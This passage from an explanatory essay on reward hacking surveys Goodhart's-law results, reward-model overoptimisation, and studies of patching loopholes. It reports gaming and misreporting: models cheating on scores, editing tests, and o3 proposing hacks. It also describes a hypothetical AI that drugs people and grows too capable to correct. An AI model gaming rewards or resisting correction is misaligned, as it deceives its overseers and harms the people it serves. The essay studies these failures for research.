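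Majka and El-Mhamdi studied two kinds of dependence between true values and errors. In the first, the two are jointly normal and may be correlated. As long as the true values vary more than the errors, harder selection raises the expected true value without limit, but the correlation between score and true value among the selected candidates falls to zero. They call this "benign" Goodhart because nobody is worse off, even though the measure is no longer good in Strathern's sense.

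In the second case, true values average 1, none are negative, and large errors go mainly to candidates with very little true value. Harder selection then drives the expected true value towards zero, the minimum possible here. It falls faster when errors of this kind have thinner tails. Candidates with scores above 100 have an average true value of about one ten-thousandth in one version, and about one millionth in another with somewhat thinner tails. The outcome therefore depends on which candidates get the large errors as well as on how thick the tails are.

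### Penalties for straying from the starting policy

Designers who train chatbots on a reward model usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They hope to keep the chatbot near the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate. The usual penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P, Q) = sum over answers x of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the starting policy's probability of giving answer x, and P(x) is the new policy's.

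Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty may fail if errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the starting policy's rewards have a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average. Then for any target and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit has an average proxy reward above the target.

Their construction makes very high-scoring answers slightly more common. Suppose one in t³ of the starting policy's answers scores above t, and a new policy produces such answers with probability 10/t. This adds roughly 10 to the average score. If t is 1,000, 1 percent of the new policy's answers score above t, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.15, less than the 0.19 from generating two answers and keeping the better one. If t is a million, the divergence is only about 0.0003. If scores instead followed a standard normal distribution, the same change at t = 1,000 would produce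 a divergence of about 5,000, because the starting policy would almost never produce such an answer.

If the true values are light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy must have almost the same average true value. The proxy reward can therefore be enormous while the true reward has barely changed. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the policy does no better than it would without optimisation. They also prove that if errors and true values are independent and both light-tailed, and true values have no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the expected true value of the best policy grow without limit.

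The negative theorem proves that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence would both grow during training, which might allow the true reward to grow too. A light-tailed or bounded reward would also prevent this particular failure. But bounding the reward can create a new problem. For example, a trading program might treat a large loss and a ruinous one as equally bad.

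They also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings with each of two open reward models, and used one of them to score 16,000 strings that a chatbot had written. They then searched for text that that model would overrate. For the most part, the scores looked light-tailed. A policy that used the best string from the search 1 percent of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in average reward, with a KL divergence of more than 13 from the chatbot. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so worse ones may exist, but the results give little reason to think that these models suffer from catastrophic Goodhart.

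### The measured curves

Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that the true reward does not keep rising with more optimisation, although it should if reward models' errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption is the one that fails, because policies with large errors may also show features that people dislike.

Measuring true reward with people would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest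 proxy score.

The gold score rose and then fell with both methods. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the early gains, and β determines how soon they run out. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, while the reinforcement learning curve does so at about 2.7 times its own peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully on new data with n up to 60,000.

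Independent normal errors would have kept the gold score rising with the proxy score, so the simplest kind of regressional Goodhart can't explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Larger proxies and more comparisons made the problem less severe. Penalising KL divergence worked like stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

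"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is some evidence against the idea that a more capable system always exploits a given proxy sooner, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The experiment used another model in place of human judges, so it couldn't capture mistakes in human judgement.

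These figures describe GPT-3-era systems and can't be assumed to hold for current models. METR later counted how often o3 proposed a hack, but did not vary the amount of training, so its tests cannot show where o3's true performance would peak. Newer training methods have also changed the proxy. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which Wang and colleagues describe, a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. A pass-or-fail score is bounded, so the argument from unlimited heavy-tailed rewards does not apply to it. But when the program checks only the final answer, a lucky guess with invented reasoning scores the same as a valid derivation, and a model that can edit the tests can pass by changing them.

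### Why the true reward turns down, and when to stop

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same rise and fall in small simulated environments, including grids, random networks of situations and branching trees. They drew pairs of random rewards, treated one as true, and mixed the two in different proportions to create proxies that resembled the true reward to different degrees. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 percent of experiments, which they call "common (albeit not universal)". An imperfect proxy therefore need not produce a downturn, but the figure doesn't estimate how often real projects fail, because designers don't choose rewards at random.

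They explain this with the visit counts from the previous section. Plotted by these counts, the available policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward has one direction in which it rises fastest. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, following the proxy's direction raises both rewards at first. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can't continue in the same direction, so it slides along the face towards higher proxy reward. This new direction may lower the true reward.

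Suppose a cleaning robot has eight hours a day. An hour in the kitchen is truly worth 3 and an hour in the bedroom 1, but the proxy reward swaps these values. If the robot starts out idle and follows the steepest increase in proxy reward, it adds three hours in the bedroom for every hour in the kitchen. Both rewards rise until the day is full, with two hours in the kitchen and six in the bedroom, for a true reward of 12. The robot can then raise the proxy reward only by moving hours from the kitchen to the bedroom, which lowers the true reward to 8 once it spends all eight hours there.

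A less mistaken proxy might value the kitchen at 2 and the bedroom at 1. With this proxy, the robot moves hours into the kitchen when the day fills up, and the true reward climbs from about 19 to its maximum of 24. The proxy is still wrong about how much more the kitchen matters, but optimising it fully does no harm.

Karwowski and colleagues turn this explanation into a rule for when to stop training. The designer must supply an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The proxy's values are treated as the coordinates of an arrow, and training stops when the proxy gain per unit of movement drops below the arrow's length times the sine of that angle. In the first robot example, the angle is 53 degrees and the threshold is about 2.5. The gain is 3.2 while the day is filling up and 1.4 once it is full, so training stops when the true reward peaks.

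The stopping rule prevents any decline in the true reward as long as the designer does not underestimate the angle between the true reward and the proxy. It prevented a decline in every experiment. But it has to stop optimisation before any true reward within the estimated angle would decline, so it usually stops too soon for the actual one. The average loss of reward was between 10 and 44 percent, depending on the size and type of environment, and it was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The rule is therefore most useful where a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement.

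### What the second step requires

Goodhart's law covers several results that each hold only under certain conditions, and none of them proves that every finite objective fails. If errors are independent of true values, optimisation can become useless when the errors have heavier tails than the true values, but it continues to help when both are normally distributed. Selecting by score leaves results worse than at the start only if high scores go disproportionately to bad candidates. In the geometric account, results decline only when a limit forces a trade-off, the proxy gets that trade-off wrong, and training continues past the point where results peak.

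Wang and colleagues make a stronger claim, calling reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". They argue that any practical score compresses a rich goal, so very different behaviours receive the same score. But equal scores don't favour the worse behaviour. They add that exploiting a blind spot in the score is often easier than doing the task well, which is a further condition that may not hold. A fabricated proof is usually easier to produce than a valid one, but for a simple sum the correct method may be the easiest way to pass the check.

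Designers can check for some of these conditions before they rely on a proxy. They can sample scores to look for heavy tails, as Kwa and colleagues did, and Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expensive expert judgements to estimate the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Failures that appear only after long optimisation, such as extremal Goodhart, are much harder to check for because the starting policy almost never produces them.

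## Can loopholes be closed one at a time?

A designer who can't find every flaw in a reward before training can still fix each one when the system exploits it, but the system may then find another. If OpenAI had penalized the CoastRunners boat for every full circle it made in the lagoon, the boat might have shuttled back and forth between the same three targets instead. A larger penalty would have made no difference, because it wouldn't apply to shuttling.

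Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, described this pattern in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website for technical explanations. When a penalty rules out the best-scoring behaviour, the search settles on the next best. That behaviour is often similar to the banned one, because similar behaviours tend to score well for the same reason.

### The happiness example

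Yudkowsky imagines programmers who give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Then the programmers make it more capable, and it starts to consider options that were previously beyond it.

| Round | What the AI plans | What the programmers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give people heroin | Subtract 100 points whenever the AI gives humans heroin |
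| 2 | Give people cocaine | Add penalties for cocaine, marijuana and other prohibited drugs |
| 3 | Invent a happiness drug that is not on the list | Penalise the AI for forcibly giving anyone any psychoactive drug |
| 4 | Build a separate machine to give people heroin | Extend the penalty to machines in general |
| 5 | Pay humans to give people heroin | Extend it to anyone who drugs people against their will, with an exception for the better parts of psychiatric hospitals |
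| 6 | Run advertisements persuading people to take heroin | Subtract 100 points whenever an AI persuades humans to use drugs |
| 7 | Alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates, and look after their twitching bodies | Nothing, because the AI is now too capable for them to edit it against its will |

Between rounds 6 and 7 the AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well.

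In symbols, let U_i be the AI's goal in round i, X_i the available behaviour that scores highest on it, and P_i the penalty that the programmers add after seeing X_i. The next goal is

U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i,

where P_i is negative for the behaviours the programmers describe and zero for all others. The penalty leaves every other score unchanged, so whatever made heroin attractive still counts in favour of cocaine. The new best behaviour only has to differ from X_i by enough to escape the penalty.

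Some new plans appear as soon as the programmers patch the old one. Others appear only after the AI becomes more capable. These are harder to guard against because the programmers could test the patched system thoroughly and find nothing wrong. The story also makes the programmers' task easier than it could be, because they notice each plan in time, and until the last round the AI neither deceives them nor resists being edited.

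### When the problem disappears

Yudkowsky expects the pattern to recur only when three conditions hold. The system must choose actions by searching through their consequences, or in some similar way, so that when one route to a goal is closed it looks for another. The domain must be too rich for the designer to list all the relevant behaviours similar to a banned one. And the designer must lack an exact test of what is valuable in that domain.

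Noughts and crosses does not meet the condition about richness. A designer who forbids a program to play in the centre square has only eight other squares to check. None of them works strategically like the centre, so the ban has no loophole.

Chess is far too complicated for anyone to list the good moves, but it has an exact test of success. A program can recognise every position that counts as a win, so designers never need to patch the definition of winning. (This holds only while the program can do nothing but make legal moves. If it could also edit the file that records the board, the designer would be back in a rich domain.)

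The exact test helps only if the program is good at using it. Yudkowsky imagines an early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid that move, it may move the queen to the left edge instead, because the ban doesn't fix the faulty way it judges positions.

A program that doesn't search avoids the problem too. If it only replays moves from a fixed list and someone deletes one, it won't look for a substitute. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky in the comments on his article that maximising a goal while ruling out some bad solutions "looks totally doomed", but took this as a reason not to build systems that maximise an explicitly defined goal. Yudkowsky replied that advanced systems would probably end up maximising something over a rich set of options anyway. He preferred to let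 an AI choose only among approved kinds of strategy.

### Learning what the patches have in common

The programmers in the happiness example treat each patch as a separate rule. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested treating the patches as examples from which the system could learn a more general rule.

Armstrong imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, then a red one, and so on. A robot that generalised from these prohibitions might conclude that it shouldn't break vases of any colour. Armstrong hoped the same approach could go much further. From "don't vacuum the cat", "don't use bleach on paintings" and "don't obey human orders when the human is drunk", a system might work out that it shouldn't imprison small children. He left open whether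 any set of examples would be rich enough for that.

This works only if the system prefers the intended rule to the other rules that fit the same examples. One commenter on the post was optimistic because neural networks tend to fit simple patterns first, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another pointed out that the simplest rule is sometimes wrong. If people deliver rewards by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may explain every reward more simply than an account of what those people value.

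The examples also have to vary in the ways that matter. A robot shown a hundred vases of different colours learns nothing about whether its owner minds broken windows. Yudkowsky doubted that people could supply enough variety. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it covers is very complicated, and he thought the same was true of "low-value". But a system that already has the concept of poison needs far fewer examples than one that has to learn it from scratch, and today's language models have learned many human concepts from text.

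Having the concept is not enough. The o3 model, for example, proposed a plan to cheat, even though it could identify the plan as contrary to the user's intention when METR asked. The learned rule must also affect what the system does and remain accurate while the system searches for high-scoring exceptions. A learned rule that scores behaviour is itself a proxy, so it can fail in the ways described in the previous section.

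### What happens when designers patch real systems

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a very common patch, which is to subtract points for length because reward models often favour long answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with and without this penalty. The penalty shortened the model's answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy didn't change, so the penalty seems to have caused both shifts. An overconfident answer resembles a long one less closely than cocaine resembles heroin, so the "nearest" strategy may be quite different from the blocked one and hard to anticipate.

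Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases of this kind. None reported the evidence needed to show that a correction had removed a bias rather than moved it. Researchers usually test a corrected reward on a fixed set of answers, but a new bias may appear only in the answers a model gives after training on that reward.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested a longer series of patches in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated systems of rules for areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration, and trained a language model to propose strategies that scored well under them. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the simulation added a rule against it. In five of the systems, they continued this for 100 rounds. The best scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes to the end. Many patches had banned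 the visible form of an exploit without addressing the mechanism behind it. In a separate test, multiplying the penalties in the scoring rules by as much as 20 delayed the model's first discovery of a loophole but had little effect on how many of the known loopholes it eventually found.

This experiment nearly meets Yudkowsky's conditions by design. The model earned reward for high-scoring strategies that obeyed the wording of the patches, and nothing for respecting their purpose. The result therefore shows that the pattern can persist for a long time when the conditions hold, but not how often they hold elsewhere. The early peak in scores also allows a more hopeful reading, that patching never exhausted the loopholes but left only lower-scoring ones.

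Patching can be worthwhile even if it never ends. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) automated patching while training models for counselling and story writing. Every five training steps, a second language model checked 32 recent answers for recurring faults that the reward model seemed to score highly, and could add one new penalty. A third model then checked every answer against the current list of penalties.

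Training on the reward model alone produced some odd habits. About 60 percent of the counselling replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". On an independent test of counselling, quality peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training. With the evolving penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, a higher score and a smaller decline. The list of penalties tended to grow, because the most common habits became rarer without disappearing. Baldo and colleagues also tried retraining the reward model on the habits they had found, which is fairly close to what Armstrong proposed. This didn't prevent reward hacking either, and it worked less well than adding penalties during training.

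### Two repairs that generalised further

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from the observation that a reward may be badly wrong about only a few events. They keep the designer's proxy and learn a correction, so that

repaired reward = proxy reward + correction.

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, and someone judges whether it behaves better or worse than a reference policy, which may be crude. The method then updates a learned correction to the reward to fit all the judgements so far. Two further terms in the training objective keep the correction small. They are designed to leave the reward alone where the proxy already ranked a pair correctly, and otherwise to favour lowering the reward of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one.

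They tested it on four simulated tasks with known loopholes. In one, a proxy that rewarded average speed led self-driving cars to block a motorway slip road so that other traffic couldn't join. In another, a proxy for insulin treatment gave saving money priority over the patient's health. In all four tasks, the repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy and matched or beat those from every alternative method, usually with far fewer judgements. But the judgements came from a simulation that used the true reward, because expert human judgements would have cost too much. Human judges might miss a loophole that the simulation would always detect.

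Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that if a round of repair leaves the trained policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy by the true reward. The reasoning is roughly that the repaired reward agrees with every judgement between the two and still favours the trained policy. The proof assumes error-free judgements of a particular kind on every pair of behaviours the two policies can produce, which is a stricter condition than the experiments met. The result implies that the repaired reward is unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, but only on a set containing those two policies. It doesn't cover a third policy that a stronger learner might find.

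In the other study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single processor, and compared scores on three to five tests. The researchers kept another test hidden from the agents.

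The leading method for each of the ten failures improved on the untrained model in the hidden test. The selected methods also helped in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, when the agents worked against only one test, the improvement did not generalise. This supports the idea that a system needs varied examples to learn what a set of prohibitions has in common. The tests for harmful requests, for instance, disguised them in three different ways.

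On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, according to Anthropic. On flattery, the full system closed only 23 and 29 percent in two runs that Chen and colleagues used for comparison. They originally called the paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, where "mitigate" means reduce. The new title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". The added word matters because an agent can't work on a failure that nobody has a test for. The researchers also confirmed that the agents cheated on their own scores in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier result.

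### Would the repairs survive a more capable system?

Neither study tested whether a loophole returns as Yudkowsky predicted. To do that, researchers would have to repair a system, make the same system much more capable without changing the repair, and look for new ways around it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues came closer, by training policies on the repaired rewards for longer than the repair process had. Performance held up or improved in the traffic task and a task about pandemic lockdowns, but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. Longer training gives a system more chances to find a loophole, but it doesn't add new kinds of action, as the change from round 6 to round 7 does in the happiness example.

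Chen and colleagues applied the training method afresh to each larger model. This shows that a repair can be repeated at a larger size, which is useful to a designer who expects to keep repairing. It doesn't show that a repaired model would stay repaired as it improved, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether the gains last through extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. In a separate trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, chose training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. This brought the early Opus version's safety score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. So a model can sometimes repair a more capable one, at least for failures it can measure.

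If repairs don't last, a designer's success depends on finding new loopholes before they do damage. The technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent that searches coding tasks for ways to cheat, such as obtaining a published fix instead of working one out. The agent found many that the developers had not seen during training and that their existing clean-up did not cover. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a small experiment on reward hacking, a flat penalty for detected cheating let the true reward recover and keep improving, but the researchers had to know which attempts were cheating to apply it.

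### How the law deals with avoidance

Lawmakers have long dealt with people who obey the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. Yudkowsky cites this experience as evidence that his argument applies to at least some human behaviour. When a profitable practice becomes illegal, people who expect no penalty for following the letter of the law often switch to another that is barely legal.

Liu and colleagues give an example from American drug patents. A company that sued a maker of cheaper generic drugs could delay approval of the rival product for 30 months, and some companies obtained several such delays for one product. A 2003 law allowed only one delay for each generic application. Companies could also pay a rival to settle the lawsuit and stay out of the market for a while, and in 2013 the Supreme Court held that competition law applied to such deals. Bills to stop "product hopping", in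 which a company moves patients to a slightly altered drug before a rival arrives, had still not passed in 2026. All three practices postpone competition, but the order of the reforms doesn't prove that closing one loophole pushed companies into the next, since they may have used several at once.

The 2003 law was narrow, but the court's decision applied a general standard to a practice that no statute specifically banned. Many countries have similar standards in tax law, called general anti-avoidance rules. Britain's version, introduced in 2013, lets the authorities cancel the tax advantage of an arrangement that could not reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action. A tribunal can apply that test to a scheme that no legislator imagined. The drawback is that taxpayers can't always tell in advance whether an arrangement will pass the test.

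The equivalent in training would be to replace the list of banned behaviours with a judge that checks whether each behaviour serves the designer's purpose. Such a judge could reject heroin, cocaine and the advertising campaign for the same reason. But it would have to understand the purpose and notice the scheme, and it would face many more attempts than a court does. A taxpayer can try a scheme in court only a few times, whereas each model that Baldo and colleagues trained received scores for about 100,000 answers, and every score helped it learn what the judge would accept.

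## Why do designers leave cases uncovered?

Britain has a general anti-abuse rule in its tax law because lawmakers expect taxpayers to find gaps in the detailed provisions. People who write private contracts expect gaps too, and economists and legal scholars have spent decades studying why contracts have them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their findings to reward functions. It argues that rewards and contracts are incomplete for much the same reasons, and that designers should plan for gaps from the start.

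### Rewards as contracts

A homeowner who hires a builder faces what economists call a principal–agent problem. The homeowner (the principal) relies on the builder (the agent), who may have different interests and know different things. In theory, the homeowner could solve this with a complete contingent contract, which is enforceable and fixes the builder's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Real contracts fall far short of this, even when they look complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas, delivered next Tuesday. The parties probably don't mean that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

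A reward function resembles such a contract because it attaches a payoff to each action in each situation. But when a contract omits hurricanes, a court can see that the term is missing, whereas a reward function usually produces a number for every situation, including those its designer never considered. The CoastRunners score specified what a boat earned by circling in a lagoon, and was incomplete only in the sense that nobody had chosen that number with circling in mind.

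The comparison is also imperfect because a builder has their own interests before anyone offers a contract, whereas an AI system gets its goals from its designers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designer and system still conflict as soon as the stated reward differs from what people want, because the system can then score well on its reward at people's expense. They call such systems "weakly strategic", and the boat was at most one of these. They reserve "strongly strategic" for possible future systems that might manipulate people or resist changes to their rewards.

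### Oversights and deliberate gaps

The most familiar reason for a gap is that nobody can think of everything. A designer may think of fetching coffee as one task and overlook a second, which is not harming anyone in the break room. Yet designers can expect gaps even if they can't foresee a particular one. Dharna and colleagues say that most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions. They recommend testing any new objective repeatedly and rigorously, and continuing to distrust it afterwards.

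Cost is another reason. A designer who kept looking would find more cases, but each takes time to discover, evaluate and write down. If covering a minor fault in a warehouse robot would take $5,000 of engineering time, and the fault costs $50 about once a year, it makes sense to leave it uncovered. With language models, much of the expense is paying people to judge answers. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) also treats the training of language models as an incomplete contract. It mentions these annotation costs among the obstacles to capturing human values in a reward.

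Contracts also omit matters that a court couldn't verify at reasonable cost, or that the parties can't describe unambiguously. AI designers similarly leave out what they don't know how to turn into a training signal. They can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but they would struggle to reward it for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows well. A social network can easily count clicks on its news feed, but it can't easily measure the lasting value people get from the feed. Describing the missing quality in words may not help much. As Stanczak and colleagues point out, what "no harmful bias" requires depends on the context, so a designer who adds this rule still has to decide what would break it.

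Some people leave gaps in a contract because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate then. Baldo and colleagues did something similar with their evolving penalties, adding each one only after a bad habit had appeared. This is sensible when early failures do little harm and someone is watching for them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that a designer who could either release a system now or wait for better information has to weigh the risks of releasing early. They also warn that an initial contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over the next one. A strongly strategic AI might need some inducement to accept a better reward in place of its first.

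The parties to a contract may also leave a question to a judge or arbitrator who will know the facts when a dispute arises. A company could similarly have its customer-service system pass unusual refund requests to a supervisor instead of trying to rank every possible request in advance. (Courts have rules about who loses when a term is unclear, and people fill many gaps from shared norms without going to court.)

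Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that "reward misspecification is not an accident; it is routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable." They allow that some misspecification is plain error, like bad drafting in a contract, but find those cases less interesting. But "unavoidable" is too strong for several of the gaps they list. A designer who skips a case to save money, or who plans to deal with it in the next version, could have covered it now. That decision may be reasonable, but other people can ask whether it was. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the boat race as a failure of anticipation, but it could also belong in another category, because using the game's own score saved OpenAI the work of writing a measure of progress around the track.

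### Effort moves to what the contract measures

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account as mostly a conceptual framework. The account explains why gaps occur, but not how much harm they cause. To analyze that harm, economists use a model from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991).

In their model, an agent divides effort among several tasks, or among several qualities of one task. The principal pays a fixed wage plus a bonus in proportion to measured performance. One example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores, which measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. If teaching basic skills and teaching creative thinking compete for a teacher's time, each hour spent on creative thinking costs the teacher the bonus that an hour on basic skills would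 have earned. A bigger bonus therefore draws time away from creative thinking, even though nobody has penalised it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove an extreme version of this for a homeowner and a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the builder finds an hour on one exactly as burdensome as an hour on the other, and the job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the builder completely neglects the unmeasured qualities. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then leads the builder to put every hour into punctuality. The best contract of this type is a fixed wage. It works because the builder in the model is willing to do some work without a bonus. Since the builder gains nothing from favouring either task, he will divide that work as the homeowner asks.

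*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that the opposite can happen when tasks are complements, meaning that effort on one makes the other easier. If writing clear code makes it easier for a programmer to pass demanding tests, a reward for passing them also encourages clear code, even though clarity isn't measured. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the optimal bonus for the measured task is therefore larger when the two tasks are complements.

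Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the main result to self-driving cars, where designers may have to keep the reward for speed weaker than it could be so that an unreliable reward for cooperative driving still has some influence. The fixed wage is harder to apply to AI, because an untrained system would learn nothing from a reward that is the same for all behaviour. Withholding a reward makes more sense for a system that already behaves well, such as a language model that learned to write clearly in earlier training and might lose that skill if later training rewarded only correct answers.

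### A version for AI

In the argument that Wang and Huang adapted from this model, the designer cares about N qualities, but the evaluation covers only K of them. Total effort is limited, and each unit spent on a quality improves it less than the one before. The designer wants to maximize the sum of w × q over all N qualities, where w is the value the designer places on a quality and q is how much of it the system produces.

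The system behaves as if it were maximising a similar total with different weights, which Wang and Huang call effective weights:

- for a measured quality: λ × r + (1 − λ) × w
- for an unmeasured quality: (1 − λ) × w

Here r is the weight of the quality in the score. The number λ, between 0 and 1, represents how far the score drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's goals, which the system has partly absorbed. Wang and Huang claim only that the system's behaviour fits these weights, not that the system calculates them. They suggest estimating λ by comparing how the system behaves with and without evaluation.

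Their main proposition is that an unmeasured quality never gets more effort than the designer would choose, and gets strictly less if every quality receives some effort. The total value to the designer also falls short of the best possible. This happens because the ratio of the effective weight to the designer's own weight is 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality and larger for every measured one. Since total effort is limited, the measured qualities gain effort at the expense of the unmeasured ones.

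Suppose a coding assistant should write programs that are both correct and easy to maintain. The designer values the two equally (w = 1 for each), but the score covers only correctness, with r = 1. Each quality equals the square root of the effort the assistant spends on it, and total effort is 1. The best result for the designer comes from splitting the effort equally, which gives a total value of 2 × √0.5, or about 1.414.

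If the score drives half of the assistant's behaviour, the effective weights are 1 for correctness and 0.5 for ease of maintenance. Because value grows with the square root of effort, the assistant divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, giving 0.8 to correctness and 0.2 to maintenance. The result is worth √0.8 + √0.2, or about 1.342, which is 5 percent below the best possible value.

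| Influence of the score (λ) | Effort on correctness | Effort on maintenance | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 23% |

Some loss is inevitable in all three rows, but few designers would notice the loss in the first row and most would object to the loss in the last. The percentages also depend on adding the two qualities together. If unmaintainable programs were worthless, like the building job without any attention to detail, the loss in the last row could be disastrous.

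Wang and Huang propose using the ratio of effective weight to true weight as a warning before deployment. If the people who rate a chatbot's answers struggle to tell uncomfortable truths from pleasing falsehoods, the reward model puts too much weight on pleasing users relative to accuracy, and the ratios predict flattery. Ranking qualities by this ratio seems useful, but one of the rules they derive is wrong. They say that a measured quality gets too little effort if the score gives it less weight than the designer does. But whether a quality gains or loses effort depends on how its ratio compares with the ratios of the others. If we halve the weight of correctness in the score and keep λ at 0.5, the effective weights become 0.75 for correctness and 0.5 for the other quality. Correctness then gets 69 percent of the effort, when the ideal is 50.

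### Does coverage fall as systems gain tools?

Wang and Huang argue that the problem gets worse as AI systems gain tools, such as web browsers and databases. They assume that each tool adds at least one quality, since the system can use it well or badly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the output of the first is suitable input for the second. If every pair interacts, ten tools bring 10 + 45 = 55 qualities, and a hundred tools bring 100 + 4,950 = 5,050. A developer who can check five qualities per tool covers about 91 percent of them in the first case and 10 percent in the second. As tools are added, coverage approaches zero unless the number of checks grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

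They infer that the harm from reward hacking must also grow, citing their main proposition, but that proposition doesn't compare different levels of coverage. We can see how harm changes with coverage by extending the coding example to a large number of equally valued qualities, keeping λ at 0.5. The result depends on whether, as coverage falls, each measured quality keeps the same weight in the score or a fixed total weight is divided among fewer qualities.

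| Share of qualities measured | Value lost if each keeps a weight of 1 | Value lost if a fixed total is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 33% | 6% | 18% |
| 10% | 4% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

In the middle column, the loss peaks at about one-third coverage and almost disappears as coverage falls further, because a score that covers very little has little influence. In the last column, the loss keeps growing as coverage falls. Real training may be closer to the last column, since designers need a reward strong enough for the model to learn from, however few things they measure. But Wang and Huang's conclusion depends on this extra assumption. They suggest giving the same model more and more tools and checking whether the qualities nobody evaluates get worse, but they have not yet run this test.

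### What the proof assumes

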